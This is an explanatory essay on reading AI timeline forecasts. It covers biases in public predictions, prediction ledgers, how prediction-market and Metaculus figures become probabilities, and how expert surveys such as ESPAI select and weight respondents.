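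AI Impacts also changed how statements were coded. It recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which it implied the opposite. On the first measure, "within about 100 years" is coded as 100 years away, but it would be 50 if the coder took the midpoint of the range. The median for the collection was 2037 on the first measure and 2033 on the second, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's rules.

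The data still show wide disagreement between predictors and, more weakly, a tendency to place AI about twenty years away. When Armstrong sorted the predictors by field for Grace's correction, 36% of all predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, but the share was 54% for AGI researchers and 13% for people outside the field. The resemblance to failed predictions was never strong evidence, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. Most long-range predictions were therefore excluded from the failed group, regardless of their quality.

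### AI within one's own lifetime

A popular explanation for early predicted dates for AI is that people want to live to see it. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, gave a talk about colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She had plotted the dates they predicted for this against the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched, but she did not keep the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, turned her observation and a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau into a "law" that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly's own collection of predictions was weak support, because only about half fell within the predictor's lifetime, even assuming that everyone would live to 100.

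Armstrong and Sotala tested whether predictions of AI's arrival cluster around the predictor's expected death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would fall in that range by chance.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tests whether people predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths. If they did, a 70-year-old would predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old. In the cleaned data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, or almost zero. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI, but could still hold for mind uploading, which might save the predictor's life.

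### Who speaks and who gets repeated

People choose whether to state their forecasts publicly, and that alone can shift the dates found in public statements. Suppose 100 researchers hold the views below, and everyone who speaks is honest.

| Expected date | Researchers | Share who speak publicly | Public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 2040 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 2050 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
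| 2070 | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 2100 | 20 | 10% | 2 |

The median researcher expects AI in 2050, but ten of the 19 public statements are for 2030, so the median statement is 2030. Collecting statements from 10,000 such researchers would still give a median of 2030. A coder who knew the shares in the third column could correct for them, but in practice nobody knows those shares.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect shares like these. People tend to say what they think others don't believe, which favours very early and very late dates. Early dates are also more alarming, so speakers and publishers find them more interesting. Some views also go unmentioned because they aren't relevant to the topic. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 have a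 reason to mention it.

Coders can add bias by recording predictions that AI will arrive by a certain date and ignoring predictions that it won't. The MIRI collection included Kurzweil's side of a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but left out his opponent's.

To estimate how biased public statements are, AI Impacts compared them with seven surveys of roughly similar people. Three surveys gave later dates, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts estimates the bias at less than a decade, but this is a rough guess from a few small and imperfectly matched groups. The comparison would also miss any bias that surveys share with public statements. People who expect fast progress may be more likely to go into AI, and AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this could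 make experts' dates too early by decades.

Journalists then select again when they report these statements. Demis Hassabis gave a range of "two to three years" in an interview. The headline in Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), kept only the early end of that range, while Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) kept the late end. A coder who counts each article as a separate forecast would count Hassabis's opinion several times.

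Copying between forecasters is harder to detect. A participant in the discussion thread *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* thought the predictors in the 2012 collection very rarely cited one another. Rare citation is weaker evidence that forecasts are independent now that so many forecasters watch the same METR charts.

Speakers may also want something from their audience. Hassabis is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Tom's Guide reports that he has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. This is a reason to expect him to stress his earlier dates, though it doesn't mean he disbelieves them.

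### Ledgers of predictions

Several websites now record public predictions and grade them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 of what it calls the "loudest" predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Entries include a grading rule, links to dated evidence and a history of verdicts. This is clearly better than relying on anecdotes, because the site shows misses alongside hits and readers can challenge a verdict.

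The ledger's entry on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, may be open to challenge. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The ledger marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. But Hinton's forecast was about how well machines would perform, not how many radiologists would have jobs. Although the growth shows that his advice was bad, it doesn't settle whether the software was better at the work.

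On the forum LessWrong, the writer jessicata grades a "convenience sample" of predictions every year. Of the 11 about 2025, she judged one correct, one partly correct and nine false or probably false. Eight of the nine had expected too much too soon. She points out that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make notable short-range predictions.

A verdict of "false" in her log also doesn't show how confident the prediction was. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Another stated flatly that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Both got "false". If the flat claim counts as 100%, its Brier score is 1, while the 60% forecast scores 0.36.

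A ledger's overall score depends largely on which predictions its editors log. AI Forecast Ledger has one hit in five entries, a rate of 20%. If its editors had also logged five safe predictions that came true, the rate would be 60%, even though the forecasters would be no more accurate.

The AI Prophecy Index (2025), which lists 56 predictions, counts only resolved ones in its hit rate, so the rate also depends on when predictions can resolve. A prediction of AGI by 2035 can come true at any time but can't fail until 2035 is over, so a success could enter the score years before a failure could. The reverse is true for a prediction of no AGI by 2035. Ledgers are therefore more useful for comparing people who answered the same question than for judging how reliable AI predictions are in general.

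### What commentary adds

Public statements can be more current than survey results. The latest ESPAI answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, while Hassabis changed his estimate at least twice in 2026. Interviews also reach people who may never fill in a questionnaire. If the head of a laboratory does fill one in, the published results usually include their answer only as part of an anonymous median.

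Commentary can also include reasons, which other people can check. Hassabis said on the 20VC podcast, as reported by The Decoder, that AGI still needs continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory and more consistency. A forecaster can watch for progress on each of these without trusting his date. Reasons can also reveal a weak argument. Armstrong and Sotala found many predictions that AI would arrive once computers matched some measure of the brain, such as operations per second. These predictions assume that faster hardware is enough without a new idea. The predictors often didn't argue for that assumption, and a survey would have missed the gap because it would have recorded only the year.

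Changes in one person's statements may be more informative than any single date they give. If a speaker always exaggerates by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out when a coder compares one statement with the next. Between January and October 2026, Hassabis moved the early end of his range forward by three years and the late end by seven. Some of that shift may reflect a change in what he wanted to emphasise, since he stopped running DeepMind day to day during that period.

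## How market prices and platform forecasts are read as probabilities

It costs Hassabis little to be wrong about AGI, but on a prediction market people lose money when they are wrong. Suppose an exchange sells a "yes" contract that pays $1 if METR reports an 80% time horizon of eight hours or more by the end of 2028, and nothing otherwise. A matching "no" contract pays $1 in the opposite case. (This contract is invented, but real ones have the same form.)

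Suppose a yes contract costs 40 cents, a no contract costs 60, and the correct one pays $1. A trader who gives the milestone a 45% chance expects an average return of 45 cents on each yes contract, so she buys yes. A trader who gives it a 30% chance expects an average of 70 cents on each no contract, so he buys no. If more money comes in on the yes side, the price of yes rises until the two sides balance. Someone who believes the chance is exactly 40% has no reason to buy either contract, which is why people read a price of 40 cents as a probability of about 40%.

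Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) explain in *Prediction Markets* that if a market were truly efficient, nobody could improve on its price as a forecast by adding polls or any other available information. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, with 964 polls from five US presidential elections. The market price was closer to the result 74% of the time. But elections have fixed dates and almost always have clear results, while AI milestones often have neither.

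### How a price forms

Most real-money exchanges use an order book, which is a list of the offers people have posted. Here is an invented one for the yes contract.

| Order | Price | Number of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | 45 cents | 500 |
| Offer to sell | 42 cents | 50 |
| Offer to buy | 38 cents | 60 |
| Offer to buy | 35 cents | 400 |

The best buyer offers 38 cents and the best seller wants 42, so no trade happens yet and the midpoint is 40 cents. If someone now buys 200 contracts at whatever price is available, she gets 50 at 42 cents and 150 at 45 cents, for $88.50 in total. Her order leaves the last trade at 45 cents and moves the midpoint to 41.5. Two websites could therefore show 45% and 41.5% for the same contract, depending on whether they use the last trade or the midpoint.

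Markets with few traders are called thin, and they tend to stay thin. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since few people will trade where there is nobody to trade with. Posting an offer in such a market also reveals what the trader knows, with little chance of a profit.

The economist Robin Hanson's solution was a computer program that always offers to trade. In Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, a sponsor pays for the program and accepts that it will probably lose money. The program keeps track of qᵢ, the number of contracts on each outcome i that traders hold, and calculates a cost:

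C = b × ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b)

A buyer pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of outcome i at any moment is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

and the prices of all the outcomes always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses b, which controls how much people have to spend to move the price.

With b at $100 and two outcomes, both prices start at 50 cents. Ana thinks the milestone has a 70% chance, so she buys "yes" contracts until their price reaches 70 cents. This takes about 85 contracts and costs her $51.08, an average of about 60 cents each. Ben, the only other trader, thinks the chance is 40%, so he then buys "no" contracts until the price of "yes" falls to 40 cents.

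| | Price of yes moves | Result if reached | Result if not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 to 70 cents | +$33.65 | −$51.08 |
| Ben | 70 to 40 cents | −$55.96 | +$69.31 |
| Sponsor | | +$22.31 | −$18.23 |

Ana's $33.65 is b times the difference between the logarithmic scores of a 70% forecast and a 50% forecast. Each trader in effect earns money for improving on the previous forecast and loses money for making it worse, so a trader who cares only about expected winnings does best by moving the price to the probability they believe is correct.

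The sponsor's profit or loss depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. The sponsor loses the most when traders push the price of the correct outcome to $1. If all N outcomes started at the same price, that loss is b × ln N, which is $69.31 here. With a b of $1,000, traders would need ten times as much money to move the price by the same amount, but the sponsor could lose up to $693.

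Sponsors can start at unequal prices. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives a version for a single yes/no contract with an extra term that sets the opening price. Hanson shows that sponsors minimise their expected payments by setting the opening price to match their own probability. If the sponsor opens at 10 cents, the greatest possible loss rises to $230, but only if the milestone is reached. If 10% is the correct probability, the expected loss is at most about $33.

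### Whether the price is the average belief

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that a market price need not equal traders' average belief, though people often describe it that way. He assumed that traders care only about expected winnings and that their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Such traders bet their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced to them.

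$100 buys 250 yes contracts at 40 cents each, but only 167 no contracts at 60 cents each. Every yes contract needs a matching no contract, so the market balances when 40% of the traders are buying yes and 60% are buying no. From the price, we can infer only that 40% of traders think the chance is above 40% and the others think it is below. Their average belief could be anywhere from 16% to 64%. It approaches 16% if the yes buyers are barely above 40% and the no buyers are certain the event won't happen, and 64% if the yes buyers are certain it will happen and the no buyers are barely below 40%. For any price p, the limits are p² and 2p − p².

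Few people bet everything they have, however. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, start from traders with logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. A trader with wealth w who believes the event has probability B buys this many contracts:

x = w × (B − p) / (p × (1 − p))

A trader with $1,000 who maximizes expected log wealth and puts the probability at 45% would buy about 208 yes contracts at 40 cents each, spending $83. Each trader's demand is proportional to the gap between their belief and the price, so buying and selling balance when the price equals the average belief. If richer traders have different beliefs from poorer ones, that average is weighted by wealth.

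Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price was usually within about a percentage point of the average belief under other common attitudes to risk, provided that beliefs were not too spread out. They also examined the 2004 US election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls showed that 62% of the public expected him to win. The average belief that fitted both facts was between 54% and 59% under every combination of assumptions they tested, with Manski's assumptions giving the highest figures.

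This case was easy because the gap tends to be small when prices are near 50 cents. The gap grows near $0 and $1 and when people disagree widely, as the LEAP experts did about the Millennium Prize Problems. Its direction depends on how cautious the traders are. Very cautious traders bet heavily only when a price looks badly wrong, so people with extreme beliefs have more influence and the price moves away from 50 cents. With bold traders, it moves towards 50 cents. Gjerstad (2005) also found in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* that caution and the spread of beliefs affect the price.

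The economist Alex Tabarrok considered the dispute irrelevant. In Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), he replied to Manski that supporters of prediction markets claim only that the price predicts the event well, and that Manski had offered no better way to combine what people know. This is a good reply for elections, where many past prices can be checked against results. It is weaker for a ten-year AI contract, which has no comparable record, so the case for trusting the price depends more on theory.

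### Money locked up for years

Suppose a contract runs for five years, the exchange pays no interest, and a trader wants to earn 5% a year on her money. A dollar in five years is worth 1/1.05⁵ to her today, or about 78 cents. If she thinks the milestone has a 50% chance, a yes contract is worth 39 cents to her, and so is a no contract. She buys yes at 39 cents or less, buys no only if yes costs at least 61 cents, and does nothing at any price in between.

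The same calculation for other beliefs gives these ranges.

| Belief | Most she pays for yes | Most she pays for no | Yes prices at which she stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 cents | 71 cents | 8 to 29 cents |
| 30% | 24 cents | 55 cents | 24 to 45 cents |
| 50% | 39 cents | 39 cents | 39 to 61 cents |
| 90% | 71 cents | 8 cents | 71 to 92 cents |

For beliefs other than 50%, the range of prices at which someone would not bet extends further towards 50% than away from it. A few enthusiasts could therefore hold the price of an unlikely milestone at 20 cents, and people who think it has a 10% chance would not bet against them. Even someone certain that the milestone won't be reached would not do so, because paying 80 cents for a guaranteed dollar in five years earns only 4.6% a year.

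Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived this effect and looked for it in more than 500,000 transactions from 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably well calibrated shortly before a market closed, but for more distant events they were too close to 50 cents. Maresca puts the bias they found at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Page and Clemen's model assumes that traders hold their contracts to the end. A trader who expects others to adopt her view next month can sell then, so she may accept a price that the table rules out.

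Exchanges have started to pay interest to fix this problem. According to Maresca, Kalshi began paying it on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. If the exchange paid 4% a year and the price stayed the same, the trader who believes the probability is 50% would stay out of the market only when the price was between about 47 and 53 cents.

The interest only partly solves the problem. People who would otherwise buy stocks may want more than 4%. The exchanges also calculate interest on a position's current value, not on what the trader paid. If she buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250 instead of $500.

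When Maresca wrote in February 2026, nobody could yet measure the effect on real long-range contracts, because no market opened under the new rules and running longer than about 18 months had finished. He instead simulated markets with language models as traders. Some markets lasted four days and others two years, with and without interest. He gave them all the same available information and knew the true probability of each event.

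In the two-year markets without interest, traders invested only 17% of their wealth in contracts. With interest, they invested 62%, close to the 75% in the four-day markets, and about 83% of the loss of accuracy disappeared. Even without interest, the bias was only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the roughly 6 points that an earlier theoretical model predicts.

That last number is hard to apply to people. Maresca mentions evidence that markets of language models match textbook theory more closely than human markets do, and he set his traders' risk tolerance by describing it in a prompt. The simulation is better evidence that paying interest brings traders back than of how wrong a five-year Kalshi price is likely to be.

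### Fees and long shots

Fees can also make the price differ from the probability. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan adds fees to a model in which the two are equal. They stay equal if the exchange charges both sides the same amount for a trade, but in general they don't if it takes a cut of the winnings. The two sides then pay different fees when they win, because the holder of a 5-cent contract gains 95 cents and the holder of a 95-cent contract gains 5.

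Even when every contract carries the same fee, buyers of cheap contracts can expect to lose a larger share of their money. With a one-cent fee, someone who buys a fairly priced 5-cent contract pays 6 cents for something worth 5, an expected loss of 17%. On a fairly priced 95-cent contract, the expected loss is about 1%.

In practice, buyers of cheap contracts do worse than fees alone would explain. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi. Prices were informative and became more accurate towards closing, but cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even, while expensive ones earned a small profit. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, after the same pattern in horse racing. Whelan, Bürgi and Deng's summary of the paper reports very large average losses on contracts priced below 10 cents, where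 the bias was especially strong.

Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found a related bias in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Traders bet too much on yes in markets that mostly end in no. Market makers, who stand ready to trade with anyone, earn enough from this bias to cover their losses to better-informed traders. Those losses matter most in "single-name" markets, where the price reacts more strongly to informed trades. A contract on one AI company's next model seems likely to have the same problem, since the company's employees may know the release date.

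So a forecaster who sees an AI milestone priced at 6 cents should probably start from less than 6%. The Kalshi data suggest adjusting downward, but they cover many kinds of events, and the size of the adjustment for an AI contract is still a guess.

How a market divides the possible outcomes can also affect its prices. Page and Clemen cite research showing that people tend to start by giving each listed outcome an equal chance and then adjust too little. If Manifold's market on METR's time horizon had offered one range above 16 hours instead of two, traders might have given that range less than 30%.

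Trading should remove such errors over time if enough skilled traders look for them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's claim that his automated forecaster turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If the claim is true, many contracts were badly priced.

### What a dollar is worth after AGI

A dollar may be worth more or less to a trader depending on whether the event happens. Chen and Pennock give a formula for the price at which a trader is willing to bet a small amount in either direction. For a yes/no contract it is

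p = B × u₁ / (B × u₁ + (1 − B) × u₀)

where B is her belief, u₁ is the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens, and u₀ is its value if it doesn't.

A trader might give AGI a 40% chance by some date and expect it to make her so rich that an extra dollar would be worth only half as much to her. She would then be indifferent between buying and selling a $1 yes contract at 25 cents. If she instead expected to lose her job to AGI, and an extra dollar would be worth twice as much, she would be indifferent at 57 cents, so she would have a reason to buy yes as insurance even at a price above her own probability. A trader who expected AGI to kill everyone would have no use for the winnings from a yes contract.

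Wolfers and Zitzewitz leave this out by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets, which is reasonable for a benchmark score but not for AGI. The correction is to multiply the odds implied by the price. A price of 25 cents means odds of 1 to 3, and if a dollar is worth half as much when the event happens, the odds double to 2 to 3, or 40%. But nobody knows the right multiplier for the average trader, or even whether it is above or below one.

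In a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used the same reasoning to infer a forecast of AI from the bond market. People who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save now, so lenders would demand a higher interest rate. A standard formula puts the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) at r = ρ + γg, where ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With γ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds eight percentage points to the real rate. If that growth were certain to start in 20 years, the average rate over a 30-year bond would rise by about 2.7 points. Because long-term real rates were low, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

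This argument is open to several objections. Bond traders may not have thought much about AI, and the few who have may not be able to move such a large market or wait decades to be proved right. Some people who expect AGI might save more so that they own shares before their wages disappear, which would push rates down. Rates also move for other reasons, such as government borrowing, and this makes it very hard to infer a probability from them. If investors gave the growth scenario a 10% chance instead of certainty, the 2.7 points would shrink to roughly 0.3, which would be very hard to pick out from ordinary movements. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors weren't confident of explosive growth, but we can't use them to tell whether investors saw a 1% chance or a 10% chance.

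### The event and the written rule

A contract pays according to its resolution criteria, so its price is at best the probability that the exchange will resolve it as yes. If a contract pays when a company announces that it has built AGI, traders have to consider the company's legal and marketing reasons for making or withholding the announcement, as well as what its models can do.

The rough poll of METR staff mentioned earlier shows how large the difference can be. Suppose their 68% for a horizon above 16 hours applies whenever the question has a clear answer, which they thought about 60% likely. If an exchange settled every unclear case as no, a fair price would be 41 cents. If it settled them all as yes, the fair price would be 81 cents. Traders with the same view of AI progress could therefore disagree by 40 cents about the contract if they expected unclear cases to be settled differently.

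Traders can sometimes influence the outcome, too. Page and Clemen mention this as a risk for markets run inside companies, where the people who bet on a project may also work on it. An employee of an AI company who could delay a release by a week would be in the same position. Traders can also try to manipulate the price itself. Most of the experiments Page and Clemen cite found prices hard to manipulate, but one team succeeded on the Iowa market.

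### Exchanges, play money and scored platforms

News stories often call all of these sites prediction markets, but the numbers come from different processes.

| | What people risk | What the site shows | Likely weakness on distant AI milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, Polymarket | Real money | A price | Locked-up money, fees, long-shot bias |
| Manifold | Play money | A price | Small stakes, few traders on some questions |
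| Metaculus | Reputation and points | A combined forecast | Scores that arrive many years later |

Bürgi and colleagues describe Kalshi, which started in 2021, as the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Kalshi and Polymarket both take real money. Manifold's traders use a currency the site gives out, and they can always trade with an automated market maker, which has a different design from Hanson's.

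Evidence from sport suggests that play-money markets can forecast about as well as real-money ones. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a contest in which almost 2,000 people gave probabilities for every American football game in a season. Two hypothetical entrants that copied market prices, one from a real-money exchange and the other from a play-money site, would have finished seventh and ninth. Football traders find out every week whether they were right, though, while someone who bets on AGI by 2040 may stop using the site before the outcome is known. Hanson also cites successes for play-money markets on scientific progress, which is a little closer to AI.

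Metaculus users each enter a probability, or a whole distribution for a question about dates, and the site combines their forecasts into the Community Prediction. Most of the distortions above disappear because no money is locked up and a dollar's value after AGI doesn't matter. But users also have less incentive to correct mistakes. Traders can profit by correcting a wrong market price, while Metaculus users lose no money by leaving a bad forecast in place. When many people have already entered forecasts, one well-informed newcomer usually can't move the Community Prediction far.

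### Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI"

The most quoted number from Metaculus is probably its median date for the first "weakly general" AI system. In August 2025 the median was April 2027. In November 2025 it was November 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. The date moved 16 months later over 11 months in which AI systems improved quickly on nearly every test.

Much of this shift could have happened without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Suppose forecasters think the question has the same chance of resolving each month, with a median wait of about two years. If 11 months pass and it hasn't resolved, the median wait is still about two years, so the forecast date is 11 months later. The median wait they forecast actually rose from 20 months in August 2025 to 25 months in July 2026, so only the extra five months need another explanation.

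The resolution criteria offer one. To count, a single system has to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person in a text conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences that require common sense;
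- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The best systems now find the mathematics easy, but the limit on training data is hard to meet because developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where old SAT exams are easy to find. A company would have to remove the exams and then convince Metaculus that it had, and it would gain very little by doing so.

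Montezuma's Revenge was a famous challenge for AI research in the 2010s, when laboratories competed on Atari games. Laboratories have since mostly moved on to software and science, so the game may remain unfinished because nobody is trying. The Turing test no longer has an organiser because the Loebner competition has stopped running. The system must also be unified, able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. A language model that passes control of the game to a separate program might not qualify.

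These conditions can explain why the date is later than many people would expect from the systems themselves. They explain the recent change less well, because the rules were the same in August 2025. Perhaps forecasters gradually noticed that nobody was attempting the full set of tests as new models came out, and concluded that the missing step was for someone to decide to try. The median doesn't show whether this happened, because Metaculus doesn't ask for a separate date for each condition.

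Over the longer term, Sarma and colleagues observe, the estimates for Metaculus's weak and strong AGI questions have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even though the strong version requires robotics. A slip of 16 months is small by comparison. A forecaster who wants a starting estimate for AI that can do most office work should be careful with either number, since the weak question's requirement to play an old video game could delay its date by years without delaying AI that can do office work.

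## Which experts should count

In a prediction market, people who bet more money have more influence on the price. Someone running a survey has to choose whose answers to collect, and usually calls those people experts. The word covers at least three kinds of competence, and few people have all of them.

Three kinds of expertise are relevant to the eight-hour question. The first is knowing how AI systems work, which can give someone an idea why a model that copes with one-hour tasks fails at longer ones. The second is knowing what the leading laboratories have not published, such as the test results of a model due out in six months. The third is skill at forecasting, which means finding comparable cases, keeping probabilities consistent with each other and changing them by about the right amount when news arrives.

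| Group | Knows how AI works | Knows unpublished results | Practised at forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic AI researchers | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Laboratory staff | Yes | Yes, at their own company | Rarely |
| Superforecasters | Whatever they have read up on | No | Yes, on short-range questions |
| Economists | A little | No | Some, on growth and jobs |

These labels roughly describe a typical member of each group. LEAP draws on all four groups and, according to Murphy and colleagues, also on policy experts from non-governmental organisations.

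### When experience makes judgement reliable

Tetlock's best-known study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is about people who knew their subject well but had no special training in forecasting. From the 1980s until 2003, he collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many of the questions had three possible answers, such as more, less or about the same. On average, the experts did barely better than someone who gave each answer a one-third chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from outside it. Knowledge did help up to a point, since the experts beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing.

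If AI is similar, a careful reader of the research may forecast it about as well as a famous researcher. But Big Think cautions that it isn't clear whether Tetlock's findings apply to fields like AI. Tetlock's experts relied largely on public information, while some AI experts have seen systems that nobody else has. Extending METR's trend line is an AI counterpart to Tetlock's simple trend rules, and it puts the eight-hour milestone earlier than the LEAP experts did.

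The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they nevertheless agreed that we should trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular, so that the same signs tend to precede the same results, and the expert has had long practice with quick and clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while people who make long-range political forecasts meet neither.

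An engineer who trains AI models may meet both conditions for some questions. She guesses many times a year whether a change will raise a test score, and finds out within days or weeks, so her hunch about next month's model deserves a lot of weight. Her hunch about when machines will do every job deserves less, because she has never had feedback on a question like that. She may not notice that this hunch is less reliable, since the two can feel equally certain.

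Which expertise matters depends on how far off the milestone is. For a benchmark result due this year, hands-on experience and knowledge of unpublished results are probably most useful. For a milestone in 2040, next month's test score hardly matters, and the answer depends more on whether investment, computing power and new ideas keep coming. No group has had practice at predicting those over 15 years, which is a reason to consult several groups about distant milestones and to be suspicious of anyone who would count only one.

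### Who answered the 2024 survey

ESPAI judges expertise by publication. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses for the analysis. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 would understate the response rate, because the 19,874 still includes mistaken invitations. If the same share of all the invitations was mistaken, only about 15,300 were valid, and the rate is still about 10%.

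A rule like this is hard to rig because the organisers don't pick respondents by hand. But it gives someone who wrote a paper on reading medical scans the same weight as someone who trains the most advanced models, and it doesn't require either of them to show skill at forecasting.

The sample is large enough that random sampling error is a minor concern. If 1,580 people chosen at random answer a yes/no question and half say yes, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. But that calculation assumes that the 90% who didn't reply think like the 10% who did. Suppose half of the respondents expect a milestone by 2040. The true share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 5%, if none of the nonrespondents agree, to 95%, if all of them do.

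Even moderate differences in response rates can skew a survey. If people who expect the milestone by 2040 are twice as likely to respond as those who don't, the odds in the sample are twice the true odds, so a sample share of 50% means a true share of 33%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several checks for this kind of bias, mostly from the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate. The checks mainly test whether researchers worried about human extinction responded more often and so inflated the risk figures. They are less useful for detecting bias in the estimated dates.

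The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views on extinction. But researchers who think it silly to forecast AI progress could still have declined for that reason.

Grace and colleagues report that 95% of respondents finished the 2023 survey, up from 73% in 2022. Another 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, left without answering anything. The high completion rate rules out a large bias from people quitting at questions they disliked, but it provides no information about the far larger number who never opened the survey.

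AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate. They make up only about a tenth of the researchers, so even if their answers differed from the average by ten percentage points, correcting their share would move the result by only about a third of a point. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for that would make the forecast date earlier.

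The best check compares respondents by how much they had thought about the subject. Those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else, so activists can't be producing that median. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when such machines would arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the date estimates either.

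These checks compare respondents with each other or look at facts such as where someone studied, so none of them measures what nonrespondents believe about AI. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take part, and got 12 answers. Two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

Payment might do more to raise response rates. In a 2023 pilot, people offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It suggests paying some people much more and measuring how the answers change. The $50 rewards cost roughly $100,000, which would also pay 200 people $500 each. If $500 persuaded half of a random sample of 400 people to reply, the limits in the example above would narrow from 5–95% to 25–75%. The margin of error would rise to about seven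 points, but the narrower limits seem worth it.

### What laboratory staff know and what they stand to gain

Raising the payment for taking a survey doesn't help include experts who are never invited. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 survey think it probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, the few that build the most advanced models, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Other expert panels also include few staff from these companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Of the 227 experts whose type of employer it lists, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies.

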